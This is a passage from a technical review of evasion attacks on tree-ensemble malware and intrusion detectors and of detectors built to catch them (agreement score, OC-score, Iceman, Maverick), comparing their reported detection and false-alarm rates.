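The score was tested on PDFrate, a random forest that classifies PDF files using 202 features of their structure and metadata. One version was trained on Contagio, a public collection of 10,000 files, and another on a university's collection of more than 100,000. Earlier researchers had developed two kinds of attack on PDFrate. One adds decoy structure to a malicious file so that it resembles benign ones, and the other hides malicious content inside a benign file. The table shows the results for 100 malicious files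 per attack.

| Attack | Detector's training data | Benign | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoys, attacker knows the features | Contagio | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the training data | Contagio | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| Decoys, attacker also knows the type of classifier | Contagio | 33 | 67 | 0 |
| Hidden program | Contagio | 77 | 23 | 0 |
| Hidden program | University | 0 | 20 | 80 |
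| Hidden script | Contagio | 30 | 70 | 0 |
| Hidden script | University | 0 | 77 | 23 |
| Hidden PDF | Contagio | 93 | 7 | 0 |
| Hidden PDF | University | 81 | 19 | 0 |

Most of the decoy files landed in the disputed zone, which supports the idea that they resembled neither class closely. For the hidden programs, the result depended heavily on the training data. Of the same 100 files, 77 clearly evaded one forest and none clearly evaded the other.

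Smutz and Stavrou measured false alarms on 100,000 PDF files from a real network, 273 of them malicious. The Contagio version marked 1.6 per cent of the benign files as uncertain, and the university version marked 0.46 per cent. Even the lower rate comes to 455 files, more than the 273 malicious ones. Neither version confidently classified a malicious file as benign.

A stricter agreement threshold catches more evasions but flags more benign files. In one decoy attack on the university version, 84 of 100 files passed as benign under an ordinary majority vote, and 7 passed with an agreement threshold of 0.5. None passed at 0.8, but the share of benign files marked uncertain rose to 1.27 per cent.

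Smutz and Stavrou also trained a forest on Android apps and tested it on malware families left out of training. On average, it marked 75 per cent of a new family as uncertain and 8 per cent as malicious. With the same threshold, it marked about 4.5 per cent of benign apps in the ordinary test as uncertain. The malware was unfamiliar rather than disguised, so the result supports the claim about extrapolation but provides little evidence about deliberate evasion.

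The score works only if the members of the ensemble rely on different features. An ensemble of 100 SVMs that all used every feature flagged none of 200 evading files. When each SVM used a random tenth of the features, the ensemble marked 191 of the files as uncertain or malicious.

### Past the disputed zone

An attacker who keeps altering an input until most trees vote benign gets past the agreement score, because the vote is no longer split. Smutz and Stavrou call this a strong evasion. It succeeded for a third of the decoy files when the attacker knew the features, the training data and the type of classifier.

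The hidden PDFs, by contrast, passed because PDFrate did not decompress the embedded file, so its features mostly described the benign file around it. When Smutz and Stavrou extracted the hidden file and submitted it on its own, at least 97.6 per cent of the trees in each version voted malicious. The choice of features had created the class overlap by giving the attack and ordinary benign files nearly the same values. Unpacking the files first would remove the overlap without changing the forest.

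### Unusual combinations of leaves

The trees can also agree on the wrong class in a region that contains no training data. *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues, 2023) looks for inputs in such regions by checking which leaves they reach. An ensemble has far more possible combinations of leaves than training samples. In the paper's example, a housing dataset with 20,600 samples and eight features, eight trees had 385,214 possible combinations.

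Their detector stores the leaf combination of every training sample that the ensemble classifies correctly. For a new input, it finds the stored sample of the predicted class whose leaves differ in the fewest trees. The number of differing leaves is the output configuration score (OC-score). In the example, all the benign samples reach the same three leaves. The input (6, 5) differs from them only in tree A, so its OC-score is 1.

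Devos and colleagues prove that evading inputs have higher scores on average, but the proof assumes that these inputs use unusual combinations, an assumption that only experiments can support. In their experiments, they ran four attacks on three kinds of ensemble across eight datasets, then mixed the evading inputs with an equal number of normal ones.

The table shows the average AUC, which is the probability that a random evading input scores higher than a random normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Low-confidence attacks stop just past the boundary, while high-confidence attacks move further into the wrong class.

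| Ensemble | Attack | Leaf combinations | Vote split | Outlier detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | low confidence | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| XGBoost | high confidence | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Random forest | low confidence | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.57 |
| Random forest | high confidence | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| GROOT forest | low confidence | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| GROOT forest | high confidence | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

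The vote split (for XGBoost, how close the predicted probability is to one half) is excellent at finding inputs that barely cross the boundary but much worse at finding those the model confidently misclassifies, as the PDF results would suggest. Leaf combinations work about equally well for both kinds.

The last column gives results for the local outlier factor, which looks for inputs in sparsely populated parts of the feature space. It does little better than guessing on low-confidence attacks on XGBoost, although the leaf combinations of the same inputs are clearly unusual. These evasions stay close to the data, starting at a real sample and moving slightly into a small gap between samples, where no training sample has reached the same set of leaves. Evading GROOT forests requires larger changes, and the outlier detector does better on these attacks.

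The false alarm rate depends on where the defender sets the threshold, so AUC does not give it. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges that choosing a threshold may be difficult in practice and that it is unclear what level of detection a deployed system would need.

### Iceman: marking the regions within an attacker's reach

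*Fast Evasion Detection & Alert Management in Tree-Ensemble-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2024) presents an evasion detector called Iceman. For samples that the model classifies correctly, Iceman uses VoTE, a program that verifies tree ensembles, to find every nearby region within the attacker's budget where the prediction changes. It stores these regions and flags new inputs that lie in or close to them.

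It stores each region as one interval per feature and pools the intervals from all samples of a class, which makes the check fast but less precise. Suppose one region covers connections with 10 to 12 packets that last 3 to 4 seconds, and another covers 50 to 60 packets and 20 to 25 seconds. A connection with 11 packets that lasts 22 seconds matches a stored interval on both features but lies in neither region.

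The four case studies use recorded network traffic, traffic from connected household and office devices, and messages from the internal networks of two cars. The attack budgets were very small, from 0.01 to 0.5 per cent of each feature's range. The undefended models' accuracy on ordinary test data rounded to 100 per cent, so few samples of different classes can have had identical features. That such small changes could evade the models suggests that their thresholds lie very close to the data, although nobody counted the conflicting pairs at these budgets.

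Half of the test inputs were evasions, some of them benign traffic altered to set off an alarm. The table gives the complete system's false alarm and missed attack rates as percentages.

| Recorded data | Iceman, false alarms | Iceman, missed attacks | OC-score, false alarms | OC-score, missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APA-DDoS | 0 | 0 | 67 | 0 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Hyundai car | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
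| Ford car | 0 | 0 | 26 | 50 |

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tuned the thresholds of both detectors separately for each dataset to get the best results. A defender without examples of the coming attack could not tune them as well. A false alarm rate of 4 per cent would also be a heavy burden on a busy network, producing 4,000 alarms per 100,000 benign connections. The two researchers also report that Iceman reduced false alarms to zero, but that count apparently covers only alarms the original model had raised, not new ones Iceman created by relabelling benign traffic.

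Relabelling can also lower the priority of a correct alert if the model detects an attack and Iceman misclassifies it as altered benign traffic.

The poor OC-score results may not be typical. In Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani's *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2025), OC-score was 100 per cent accurate on data from the same Ford, compared with 56 per cent in the Iceman study. The 2025 study used a forest of 254 trees, compared with 25 in the Iceman study. More trees produce more combinations of leaves, which may make unusual combinations easier to detect, but the studies also generated their evasions differently.

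The 2025 study introduces Maverick, which replaces the search through stored leaf combinations with a neural network trained to reproduce normal combinations. It treats a combination as suspicious if the network reproduces it badly. Maverick was about as accurate as OC-score on data from two cars and 85 to 563 times as fast, which made it fast enough to check a message in less than the time between messages on a car's network.

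Each detector relies on a different assumption about where an evasion lands, and the measured false alarms come from very different tests.

| Detector | Where it expects evasions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement score | Away from the training data, where the trees disagree | 0.46 to 1.6% of benign PDF files uncertain, about 4.5% of benign Android apps |
| OC-score | In combinations of leaves that no training sample reached | 0 to 67% in the Iceman study |
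| Iceman | Just across the boundary, within a set budget of a known sample | 0 to 4% |

The PDF rates come from ordinary files on a real network. The other two rows include benign traffic that an attacker altered, so comparing the percentages does not show which detector is better.

### Attackers who know about the detector

None of these studies tested an attack designed to fool the detector and the classifier together. In the Maverick study, the attacker knows the features and the model type and trains a surrogate, but ignores the neural network that checks the leaves. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss an attacker who corrupts that network's training data or interferes with its internal workings, but don't test either attack. The decoy attacks on PDFrate came closest because they were designed to get as few malicious votes as possible, but they predate the agreement score.

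To get an OC-score of zero, an informed attacker would need an input that reaches the same leaf in every tree as a correctly classified training sample of the predicted class, and so falls in the same region as that sample. Earlier tests by Zhang and colleagues give some idea of how hard this is. Limiting the search to regions with training samples made evasion far harder on the MNIST digits but barely harder on the breast cancer data.

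A detector that rejected inputs in the empty regions could have a similar but probably weaker effect, because the search did not try every occupied region and a practical threshold would let some leaves differ. An input can also enter an occupied region without resembling the sample in it. In the three-tree example, (4, 5) lies outside the range of the benign data but reaches the same leaves as the benign samples, so its OC-score is zero. Reaching it from (7, 6) takes an L-infinity change of 3, while matching a benign sample exactly would take 4.

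Iceman has a different limit. Its stored regions extend only as far as the chosen budget, so an attacker willing to make larger changes might land outside them. The budgets are at most half a per cent of a feature's range, so exceeding them might not be difficult. The case studies apparently used the same budgets to build the regions and to generate the attacks, so they didn't test larger changes.

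### Recorded data and real attackers

The intrusion studies change numbers in recorded traffic but do not check whether the altered attack would still work when sent over a live network or to a moving car. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani leave feature changes that respect the meaning of the traffic to future work on Iceman, although their method allows a separate limit for each feature. The PDF experiments are more realistic because they use actual files, but they use only 100 per attack and do not record the time or money an attacker would spend. The Twitter spam study did assign a cost to changing each feature, but it relied on an expert's estimates.

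Evasion can fail almost entirely when the attacker is restricted. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest and an XGBoost model under constrained changes to a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used set of recorded network traffic. Under a black-box attack at the largest budget quoted, 0.5, the two models still detected 99.8 and 99.3 per cent of the altered attack traffic. A search designed for trees did little better. To rule out a weak search as the reason, the study also solved the exact evasion problem with the method of Kantchelian and colleagues, and found both models robust under its constraints.

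This does not contradict the tiny evasions in the Iceman study, because the data, models and permitted changes all differed. But it means some detectors may have few evasions to catch when only realistic changes are allowed. For those detectors, flagging unusual inputs would add false alarms for little gain in security.
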